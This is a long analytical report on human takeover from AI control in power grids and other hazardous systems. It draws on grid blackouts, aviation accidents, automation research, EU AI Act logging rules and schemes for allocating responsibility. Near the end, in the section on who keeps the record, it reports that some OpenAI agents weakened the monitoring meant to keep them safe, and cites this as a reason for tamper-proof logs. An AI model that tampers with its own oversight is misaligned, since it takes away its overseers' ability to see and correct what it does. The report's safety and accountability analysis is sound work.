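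The number of seconds a driver needs to take over does not apply to a grid operator, who usually has more time but also more to understand. A driver who looks up sees most of what matters through the windscreen, while the operator has to piece together the state of a network from several screens. Nearly all the driving results also come from simulators, often after only a few minutes of automation, whereas an AI might run part of a grid for most of a shift.

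Few researchers have measured how long control room staff need to take over from an AI. The closest evidence concerns operators diagnosing a fault after automatic systems have acted. In a simulator study at Halden in Norway in 2006, fourteen crews of licensed nuclear operators faced a broken tube that leaked radioactive water into one of the plant's steam generators. They had to identify the affected generator and isolate it. In the standard version, which such crews practise regularly, this took them roughly 10 to 21 minutes. In a harder version, a second fault removed the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak, and the crews needed roughly 20 to 45 minutes.

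Nuclear designers have long allowed for the time a person needs to take over. German rules required automatic systems to cope with an accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action. An operator needs far less time than that to cancel one visible switching action, but may need much of it to find out why an AI has stopped controlling the system.

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported in 2001 that air traffic controllers in a simulator were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it. They had the same radar picture in both cases.

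### Eight minutes in the Czech Republic

A recent grid failure shows how hard it can be to understand a fault even for people who are already in control, with no handover from an AI. *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, reports that a 400-kilovolt line failed at 11:51:08. The Czech grid company had calculated from its model that a smaller line would then carry 98.2% of its capacity. But several generators also lost output, and the smaller line was at 126% by 11:52 and later reached 143%.

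The dispatchers started work immediately. They looked for a way to reroute the power and found none that would help. They then simulated changes to power station output and judged these too slow. Meanwhile, they could not tell which generators had failed, partly because some of the smaller ones sent no live data to the control room. One large unit was producing nothing, but its circuit breaker was still closed. A dispatcher phoned to ask about that unit at 11:58:25, more than seven minutes after the line failed.

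At 11:59:44 the operator switched off the overloaded line to prevent permanent damage. The last lines connecting the area disconnected about three seconds later, and the isolated area collapsed within 780 milliseconds. The country lost 28% of its electricity consumption. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) confirms in its final findings that the unexpected loss of generation caused the growing overloads.

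The dispatchers had eight and a half minutes and noticed the problem at once, but they could not complete the second step of the time test. Someone who took over from an AI at 11:52 would have started further behind. An AI would also have lacked the data the dispatchers were missing, so it might not have done better.

### The Iberian blackout

Some grid failures leave no time for diagnosis. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in more than twenty years. It was not an AI failure and is relevant here only for its timing. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes it to a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control and generator disconnections. When the voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further.

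The timeline below combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) with Gouverneur's slides in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

| Time | Seconds since first major loss | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across five provinces |
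| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | 24 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 27 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

CSN (2026), Spain's nuclear regulator, also puts the collapse of the system at 12:33:24. The whole sequence took less than half of a 60-second transition period. A person who received a takeover request at the first loss and responded as fast as the average driver in the countdown experiment would have touched the controls just as the third loss began.

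Spain had equipment, called *shunt reactors*, that could have lowered the voltage. Shunt reactors absorb reactive power, the part of the power flow that largely determines voltage. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators switch the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

The operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what the generators supplied, according to pv magazine. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that the programs that help operators assess the state of a grid may run only every five or ten minutes, or when an event triggers them. If they run every five minutes, a blackout like this one could begin and end between two runs.

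People did have time to act earlier that day. Spain's voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. In the last half hour, Spanish and French operators stopped two sets of oscillations by switching lines on and reducing the power flow between their countries. These steps also raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. A person who took over at noon could still have changed the outcome, but by 12:32:57 it was almost certainly too late.

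### Air France 447

In one well-documented aviation case, automation suddenly returned control to a trained crew. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, and about a second later one of the two co-pilots said that he had the controls. The captain was resting outside the cockpit.

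The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

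By the standards of the driving studies, this was an excellent takeover. But the crew did not then understand the situation, and the display made it harder to understand. When the measured speed fell very low, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The French accident investigators also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

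Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the accident does not show that such takeovers are impossible. A grid company should have its operators practise the failures that make its AI hand over. It should also check that its alarms do not stop sounding when the situation gets worse.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such failures are likely. Designers who automate a process because they consider people unreliable still leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest. They also expect the operator to watch a machine that they installed because it does the job better, and to notice when it is wrong.

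Bainbridge's argument about skill is still the most troubling. An operator takes over when something unusual has happened and so needs more skill than usual, but automation has removed the routine work that builds and maintains that skill. The first operators of an automated plant may do well because they once ran it by hand, but their successors lack that experience.

She also observed that operators who ran a process manually often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an AI needs the same feel but may have only a minute to get it.

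Engineers call this loss of awareness being *out of the loop*. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system. After it failed, participants who had left all the decisions to the system took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had noticed much the same information but understood less of what it meant. A better display would therefore only partly help, because people understand a situation partly by making the decisions that led to it.

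Long stretches of watching make it harder to take over in time. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Rafaela Vasquez had almost exactly this kind of job in the Tempe test car.

### Keeping people in practice

One remedy is to return automated tasks to people from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice when that system missed a fault. Nearly everyone did this poorly at first. Some participants then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they caught significantly more of its failures than participants whose gauges had stayed automated.

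Ten minutes is short enough that a control room could try something similar when work is slow. However, the participants were not professionals, and the experiment lasted only an hour and a half. It also measured how well people caught the automation's errors, which is only part of what they need to run the system without it.

Evidence on that second ability is less encouraging. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors performing colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

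All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They kept doing some examinations without the AI throughout, so regular unassisted work did not prevent the decline. The study was observational, though, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have become less attentive rather than less skilled, if they had come to expect the AI to point things out, but the result would be the same for a patient or a grid customer.

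Different skills fade at different rates. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various kinds of automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Control room work consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these, so operators who can still click through a switching sequence may no longer be able to choose the right one. A company that wants to test its operators' skills should give them a problem to diagnose.

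### Where takeover is realistic

Whether a person can realistically take over a decision depends on both how much time is available and how much diagnosis is required. The times below are rough.

| Decision | Time available | Can a person take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a cascade of automatic disconnections | Seconds | No |
| Cancel one pending action | About a minute | Yes, if the request displays the action, its deadline and a way to cancel it |
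| Diagnose an unfamiliar combination of faults | Several minutes | Not reliably, especially after a long spell of AI control |
| Choose among prepared remedies for an overload | Ten minutes or more | Usually, with recent practice |
| Reschedule trains that have stopped safely | Many minutes | Yes |
| Plan for the evening peak | Hours | Yes |

The case in the third row is the most dangerous, because several minutes seems like enough time but may not be. A company could make a successful takeover more likely by having a second operator follow the network whenever the AI is in control, so that one person always knows its current state. The cautious fallback that a grid needs when nobody responds would also help, because it gives the operator more time.

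When a decision takes only seconds, an operator can learn from a takeover request what is happening but cannot take over in time. Power grids have long left such decisions to automatic protection rather than expecting operators to make them. A person can still decide beforehand whether the AI should be in control, for example before a storm or while several lines are out for repair. The duty operator could reasonably answer for that decision, provided they have the authority to refuse AI control.

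## Whether anyone can establish afterwards who was in control

In the hypothetical blackout, whether the operator could have cancelled the switching action depends on what the screen displayed at 18:02:50. Someone has to establish that afterwards, perhaps months later, from whatever the computers stored.

An accurate record of who was in control matters most if responsibility passes with control, because an error of a few seconds can then shift the blame from a company to a person. The same error can decide whether a supplier is liable if it answers only while its AI is in control. Dividing responsibility by degree takes even more evidence, since a court also has to establish what each party knew and could have done. If one named person or the grid company answers throughout, victims and regulators know whom to approach whichever mode was active. That person may still need the record to show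 that nobody could have intervened in time, and the company may need it to recover money from its supplier, but victims don't have to wait for either issue to be settled.

### What a record has to contain

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI that acts physically, recommends recording who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient actually took over. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* would also record any difference between the role a system officially has and the role it plays in practice. For a power grid, an adequate record would include at least:

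- **The mode of each function,** since the AI may run some functions while people run others.
- **Every request and response.** The record should identify who or what requested a change and why, and which individual accepted, refused or ignored it.
- **What each side knew.** For the operator, this means the screen as it looked at the time, including the alarms. For the AI, it means the data it received.
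- **Actions already scheduled.** Each needs its deadline and the last moment at which somebody could have cancelled it.
- **The software version and settings,** including the operating limits and the transition period.
- **Synchronised time** across all the equipment.

The last item is easy to neglect. Suppose the workstation recorded the operator's acceptance at 18:02:50, but its clock was 25 seconds slow. The operator actually accepted at 18:03:15, five seconds after the line tripped. So the AI was still running the network when the power went out, although the transition period had ended ten seconds earlier.

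Investigators of the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada had to reconcile records from many unsynchronised clocks to establish the order of events. North American standards now require certain disturbance recorders to keep their clocks within two milliseconds of standard time. Those recorders track faults and circuit breakers, but a control room would also need to synchronise its records of exchanges between the AI and its operator just as closely.

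### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the supplier and the operating organisation. The article is more specific only about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the logs must show when each use started and ended and who verified the result. It does not explicitly require suppliers of other high-risk systems, such as those used to control a power grid, to log who accepted control.

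A regulator could reasonably read the general wording to include handovers, since a change of control is clearly relevant to risk. But a supplier that logs only inputs, outputs and errors could argue that it has complied. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these logs are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor delegation. German law and the new UN vehicle rules are more explicit about what cars must record.

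Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the supplier to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the operating organisation. Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The duty applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control", in the European Commission's published text, so the grid company may have nothing to keep if the AI runs on the supplier's servers. The duty also covers only logs that the AI system generates, so it may not cover commands the operator types into other control software after a handover.

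Six months is short compared with how long legal disputes take. Someone injured by a defective product generally has three years to sue under the EU's new product liability rules. A company would be foolish to delete its logs after a large blackout, but it might well delete the logs of earlier handovers that nearly went wrong. Those logs would help show whether it had ignored a pattern.

Complying with the logging duty doesn't prove that anyone could oversee the AI. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that logging and human oversight are separate duties. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the law's literal requirements without supporting a finding that effective oversight was possible.

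*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how one company set up logging to meet Article 12. The work took about 32 person-hours, and afterwards staff could trace what the AI had done. But the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who oversaw the system. Recording the individual would have required changes to the login system and might have conflicted with privacy. A control room where everyone on shift shares one login would have the same problem.

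### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was guiding both aircraft from Zurich. Each also carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects an approaching collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

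| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
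| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because no automatic link sent its advice to the ground. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision alert, and nobody in the control room noticed an audible alert at 21:35:00. He told investigators that he had not noticed the Boeing crew's report either. Part of it overlapped with a call from a third aircraft on his other frequency.

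The rules on whether to follow air traffic control or TCAS were contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to TCAS advice, but another of its documents left the choice to pilots' "best judgement". The Tupolev's manual ranked air traffic control above TCAS for avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. BFU listed these contradictions among the causes of the accident.

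ICAO's wording now clearly requires pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the same rule.

Another part of the 2002 rules is more relevant to handovers: once an aircraft left its assigned path to follow TCAS, the controller "ceases to be responsible" for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. On that wording, the Zurich controller's responsibility ended when the Boeing began to descend, a few seconds after 21:34:56. He had no way of knowing this, and at 21:35:03 he repeated the fatal instruction. The Boeing's crew did not report the descent for another sixteen seconds.

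A British military rule, *Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, still ends the controller's responsibility when the aircraft departs from its clearance, or when the pilot reports the TCAS advice. The BFU recommended work on sending the advice to controllers automatically. Simulations described in SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) showed that this was feasible, but did not establish which procedure would be best or how much safer flying would become. A grid company can avoid part of the problem by making every change of control depend on a signal that both the AI and the operator receive.

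In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide over the 2002 collision, according to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*. Three managers received suspended twelve-month prison sentences because they had tolerated the practice of leaving one controller alone at night. The court fined the fourth, the project leader in charge of the maintenance, 13,500 francs, and acquitted four other defendants. The judge rejected the excuse that somebody else could have prevented the disaster, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*. A man whose wife and two children died in the collision had stabbed the controller, Peter Nielsen, to death in 2004.

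A German court had meanwhile found the German state responsible. A letter of agreement put Zurich in charge of that airspace, but the court ruled that Germany had never "effectively transferred" the task to Switzerland (DW, *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision*, 2006). The investigators had an unusually good record of the final minute, including the pilots' conversations, but the judgments depended largely on the night staffing and on whether Germany had validly handed over control of its airspace.

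### Control that changes just before the harm

A record of who was in control at the moment of impact can be accurate and still mislead, as in the 16 Tesla crashes with last-moment handovers. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that in the eleven crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. A simple log would still record the driver as in control of each car that had just switched off Autopilot.

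The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* describes NHTSA's 30-second reporting window, which avoids this problem but determines only which crashes a manufacturer must report, not who was to blame. A 30-second window would cover the invented blackout, because the AI gave up control 20 seconds before the line tripped. If the operator had accepted control 15 seconds sooner, the gap would have been 35 seconds and the blackout would have fallen outside the window, although the AI would have made the same mistake.

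### Mode confusion

People can also take control without knowing it. *Mode confusion* is believing a system is in one mode when it is in another. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but had entered 33 in a mode where it meant 3,300 feet per minute. The investigators could reconstruct the descent but could only infer what the pilots had believed.

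NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 car crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was initially thought to have been in use. In 111 of them, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA studied 55 of these closely and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the steering switching off. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Tesla's automatic steering. In the competing cars that NHTSA tested, doing this only paused the steering assistance, which then resumed by itself.

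A log would list each of these events as a driver override, which sounds like a deliberate decision to take control. Another 131 crashes remained indeterminate even after NHTSA reviewed the available evidence. Control-room software could reduce the ambiguity by prompting the operator to confirm which functions they are taking back and recording the answer. The operator's actions afterwards are also evidence. Someone who spends the next minute working on a substation that the AI still controls has probably misunderstood the handover.

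### Approval without review

Mode confusion is an honest mistake about who is in control. In other cases everyone knows who is formally in control, but that person approves nearly everything the AI proposes. Spanish police use software called VioGén to score the risk that a violent partner will attack again, and officers can raise the score if they think it is too low. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's score in about 95% of cases.

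That figure alone doesn't prove that the officers were careless. The time a person takes can reveal more. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims selected by an algorithm in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to study a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account.

Ordinary logs don't distinguish careless approvals from careful ones. A security standard that *Agentic process evidence* quotes requires audit logs to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. An operator who clicks "approve" without reading would still produce a complete entry. An organisation chart is even weaker evidence, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. It recommends documenting who reviews the AI, what they may decide, what should make them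 intervene, and what happened when the AI behaved abnormally.

A grid company should also record how long each proposal was on the screen and which supporting information the operator opened. Operators could make the recorded times misleading by waiting ten seconds before they click, and they may reasonably object to being monitored so closely. Simulator tests that include deliberately bad recommendations are harder to cheat and less intrusive.

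### Which step caused the harm

Even a complete log may leave room for argument about which step caused the harm. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows this with a simulated AI that works in four steps. One step retrieves information, another acts on it, and the other two don't affect the result. One method, which attributes the outcome to the latest step that still affected it, identified the action as the cause in all 60 test runs. Another, which attributes the outcome to the step whose own choice made the most difference, identified the retrieval in 52 of them.

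Mahale considers both answers defensible because they address different questions. On a grid, the two candidates might be a bad demand forecast and the switching decision that relied on it. If different companies supplied the forecasting and switching software, the choice of method could decide which of them pays. To use the method that picked the retrieval, an investigator must also be able to rerun the decision with the same random numbers, which ordinary logs may not include.

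Mahale used a deliberately simple simulation and did not test a working system. Real systems are likely to be harder. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when several AI agents contribute to a decision, the evidence is spread among them and no single log contains all of it.

### Who keeps the record

The party with the most to lose often holds the evidence. For 510 of the Tesla crashes, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions and had video and data logs for only some. Tesla also did not learn of every crash, because it mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record.

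In the Benavides case, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash. The jury saw the data only because a copy had survived on the car's computer, where an expert for the victims' side recovered it. It emerged that the car had also sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the collision. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything.

The Überlingen crash shows that a second copy of the data is useful even when nobody has a motive to hide anything. The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's had stored altitude data from both aircraft, and investigators read its damaged memory chip bit by bit. Investigators could also hear what the pilots said to each other, but had no comparable recording from the control room. BFU recommended recording the background sound at controllers' desks and saving what their screens displayed.

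A grid supplier and its customer could each keep a full copy of the record, so that neither could quietly change it. Changes would also be detectable if each new entry included a short code calculated from the previous entry, and the company sent the latest code to the regulator every few minutes. Anyone who later altered an old entry would have to change all the codes after it, and those codes would no longer match the regulator's. This does not help if the software never recorded an event or recorded it wrongly.

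The AI may also be able to interfere with the record. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe. An AI that controls a grid should therefore be able to add entries to its log but not delete them or switch the recorder off. A separate device should record the commands that reach the equipment.

### The grid example

Even if the grid company had kept all the items listed above, with synchronised clocks and a protected copy, an investigator could answer only some of the questions about the invented blackout.

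| Question | Would the record settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the AI schedule the switching action before the handover? | Yes |
| Did the operator's screen display the pending action? | Yes |
| Did the operator understand it? | No, though opening the list of pending actions would be a clue |
| Was there time to cancel it? | Partly. The deadline is on record, but only tests can show how long operators need |
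| Why did the AI request a takeover? | Yes if a preset rule triggered the request, perhaps not if the AI used its own judgement |
| Did the action cause the blackout? | Partly. Engineers would have to simulate the network without it |
| Was a 60-second transition period reasonable? | No |

The battery example would need a much longer record, because the relevant handover took place at 16:00, an hour and a half before the blackout, when nothing had yet gone wrong. An investigator would want to know whether the AI told the operator that the battery was nearly empty, and whether that operator told the next shift. If the two operators spoke in the corridor, the AI's logs will not show what they said.

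Without a reliable record, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what. In a product liability claim, a court can presume a defect if the supplier withholds evidence. An operator facing dismissal may have no such help, and may have only their memory to challenge a log that the employer controls.

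## Ways to fix the boundaries of responsibility before operation

Companies and regulators can avoid many of these disputes by agreeing beforehand on a rule that identifies who answers for each decision, even if they don't yet know who will make it. For example, the rule "whoever chose an action answers for it until somebody else confirms it" works for any sequence of modes, provided the records show who chose and who confirmed.

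That rule leaves open when control may change, who holds it if a handover fails, and who pays. Other hazardous industries use handover procedures, contracts, insurance and change approvals to settle these questions. Software rules for shifting authority are newer, and researchers have tried the ones described here only in simulations or on constructed cases.

### A list of decisions by mode

A company can list every type of decision, assign each to a person, an AI or both in each mode, and name who answers for it. It can put the list in its operating procedures, and a regulator can make the list a condition of the licence.

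Sharma and Pursiainen offer a starting point for grids. They would let an AI balance loads within milliseconds, or stop a cascade, without a person. A person would supervise the AI in steady conditions, approve any reconfiguration of the network, and make the strategic choices in a crisis. Such a list can fail when an action fits two entries. The switching action in the invented blackout reconfigured the network, so it needed approval, but it may also have been an attempt to stop a cascade, which the AI could do without approval. The list therefore has to specify which entry takes precedence.

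Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, propose a notation for finding such conflicts and gaps. Each entry has the form "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)". The actor is a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, with an asterisk if it belongs to an AI. The entry also gives the type of responsibility, such as a task that comes with a role, a causal contribution or legal liability. Two entries for a grid might be:

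- Grid AI (A) is task-responsible for listing every pending action in a takeover request* (O).
- Duty operator (A) is task-responsible for confirming or cancelling each listed action (O).

A diagram then links the entries to show who is subordinate to whom, who relies on whose output and who acts in place of whom. A team of engineers, lawyers and users checks each entry against a set of guidewords. The grid examples here are invented.

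| Guideword | Problem it might reveal on a grid |
|---|---|
| Insufficient | The takeover request lists pending actions but not their deadlines |
| Misassigned | The operator must cancel actions on equipment they cannot reach |
| Overloaded | One operator receives requests from two AI systems at once |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The operator and the AI both rebalance the same district |
| Missing | Nobody has to hold the network if the operator does not respond |
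| Early, late or out of order | The operator accepts control before the list appears |
| Incorrect | The list includes an action that the AI has already cancelled |

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the Tempe crash and on an AI they are developing to predict diabetes complications. Their Tempe diagram traces how Uber's weak risk assessment led to a late warning from the software, which left more of the risk with the safety driver. They note that no court tested Uber's liability for the crash.

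The exercise analysed a crash whose cause was already known, so it does not show that the method would have predicted it. The notation also describes tasks rather than points in time, so a grid company would need a separate diagram for each mode and another for the transition period, when most problems are likely to occur.

### Aviation's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a way to approve a division of authority before an AI enters service. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and uses authority to distinguish the higher levels.

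| Level | What the AI does | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically while the person monitors it and can override everything | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions fairly independently, though the person can intervene in any action | Partial |
| 3A | Acts by itself, and the person can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited |
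| 3B | Acts with no person involved | None |

An AI's level stays the same when its mode changes. The applicant has to classify the system by its highest capability and choose the higher level if in doubt. An AI that advises grid operators for 23 hours a day and runs part of the network for one would therefore need the evidence required for that hour, even if its supplier described it as an adviser. It would be at Level 2B if the operator could intervene in everything, and probably at 3A if the operator could step in only after an alert.

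EASA's Level 2B allows the AI and the person to redistribute tasks in real time, so a regulator can approve changing roles without approving each change. But the level only affects how much evidence the applicant has to produce, and EASA (2026) still suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible under advanced automation. EASA also warns against splitting a system into small functions when classifying it, but a list of duties needs that detail. A grid regulator that borrowed the levels would therefore also need a separate list of duties.

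The levels are not yet binding. EASA published the guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and it hopes to extend these specifications to other areas of aviation later. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on Level 3, covering operations in which the person is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

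### Operating limits and triggers

Operating limits define where an AI may act, and triggers define when control passes between the AI and a person. The supplier usually proposes both and the operating organisation sets them, sometimes with a regulator's approval. They fail if nobody measures the relevant condition or if the threshold is wrong.

Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026), in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, propose triggers for passing authority between a central system and the self-driving vehicles it directs. Authority goes to whichever has the better information. A vehicle takes over when it nears its target, its sensors contradict the central system, the central system's data are outdated, or the target is equipment that reports little about its own state. Authority returns to the central system when the job is finished or the vehicle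 detects a deadlock. If neither has reliable information, the vehicles stop and wait for clearance.

In the simulation, two vehicles approached a transfer point that the central system wrongly treated as ready. With fixed authority, the second vehicle committed itself at 12 seconds and neither vehicle could finish. With the triggers for transferring authority, the first vehicle took authority at 7 seconds and corrected the central system's information, and both vehicles finished. The simulation covered a single scenario with thresholds set by hand, and authority passed between two pieces of software, not between software and a person.

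The trigger for contradictory information would suit a grid. In the Czech failure, a line was soon carrying far more than the company's model had calculated. A gap that large is a good reason to take control away from an AI that relies on the same model. But stopping to wait for clearance is not an option on a grid.

### A rule for when to switch

A trigger should also reflect how likely the person is to step in. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derive a rule for this from four quantities:

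- **D** is how much the person would save by taking control, compared with leaving the AI in charge.
- **h** is the cost of switching for the person, such as the effort of working out what is going on.
- **a** is the cost of switching for the AI.
- **p** is the probability that a person who ought to override the AI does so.

If the AI does not ask for help, an override saves *pD* on average and costs *h*. If the AI asks and the person accepts, the handover certainly saves *D* but costs *h* + *a*. Relying on the person to override is therefore best when

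h ÷ p ≤ D ≤ a ÷ (1 − p)

The saving has to be large enough to justify the person's effort even though they may not act, but not large enough to justify paying extra to make the handover certain.

Suppose *h* is 3, *a* is 2 and *D* is 6. With an alert operator whose *p* is 0.7, relying on an override gains 1.2 on average and an agreed handover gains 1, so the AI does not need to request a takeover. With a tired operator whose *p* is 0.3, relying on an override loses 1.2 on average, so the AI should request one. Both limits can hold only if *p* is at least *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here. If *p* is lower, a company should not count on unprompted overrides.

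The published rule needs a correction for inattentive operators. When *p* is 0.3, the rule prescribes an agreed handover once *D* exceeds about 2.9. But Banik and Hovakimyan's cost table assigns that handover a cost of 5, so it is worthwhile only when *D* exceeds 5.

They tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height, with a simulated person whose attentiveness they chose in advance. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 40.5, 6% less than with the person always in control and 11% less than with the AI always in control. A simple rule that switched whenever the error crossed a fixed limit did worst, at 55.3. The trigger "Start AI control when an overload is less than five minutes away" is also a fixed limit, so a grid company should check in a simulator that it does better than never switching.

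### Checks that a good score cannot offset

Some systems combine several warning signs into one score, so a good result on one can hide a bad result on another. To prevent this, Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a *runtime assurance contract*, which is a set of software rules rather than a legal agreement. Every mandatory check must pass before each consequential action. The checks cover whether the action is within the AI's limits, whether its data are fresh, whether this version of the AI is allowed to do the task, and whether a qualified reviewer is available in time if the action needs one.

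A failed or unknown result blocks the action. If a required reviewer does not answer by the deadline, the system waits or stops, and never treats silence as approval. The contract must also name an accountable role and an owner for the safe fallback.

Zabolotnii tested the checks on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. A score with example weights let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, but a score tuned in hindsight did exactly as well as the checks. On 124 new cases written by another company's AI model, the checks let through 35 of 79 dangerous actions because they had no way to detect those dangers. A check for undisclosed pending actions might have prevented the invented blackout, but only if somebody had thought to include it beforehand.

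### The handover procedure

Air traffic control already has a detailed procedure for handovers between people. When one American controller relieves another, the newcomer studies the position, receives a verbal briefing and states that they have assumed responsibility. The departing controller then checks for omissions and watches long enough to see whether the newcomer needs help.

The Piper Alpha disaster shows why the briefing matters. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea oil platform removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump after another one failed. Escaping gas exploded, and 167 people died. The invented blackout has the same pattern, because the person taking over may not have known what the previous controller had left unfinished.

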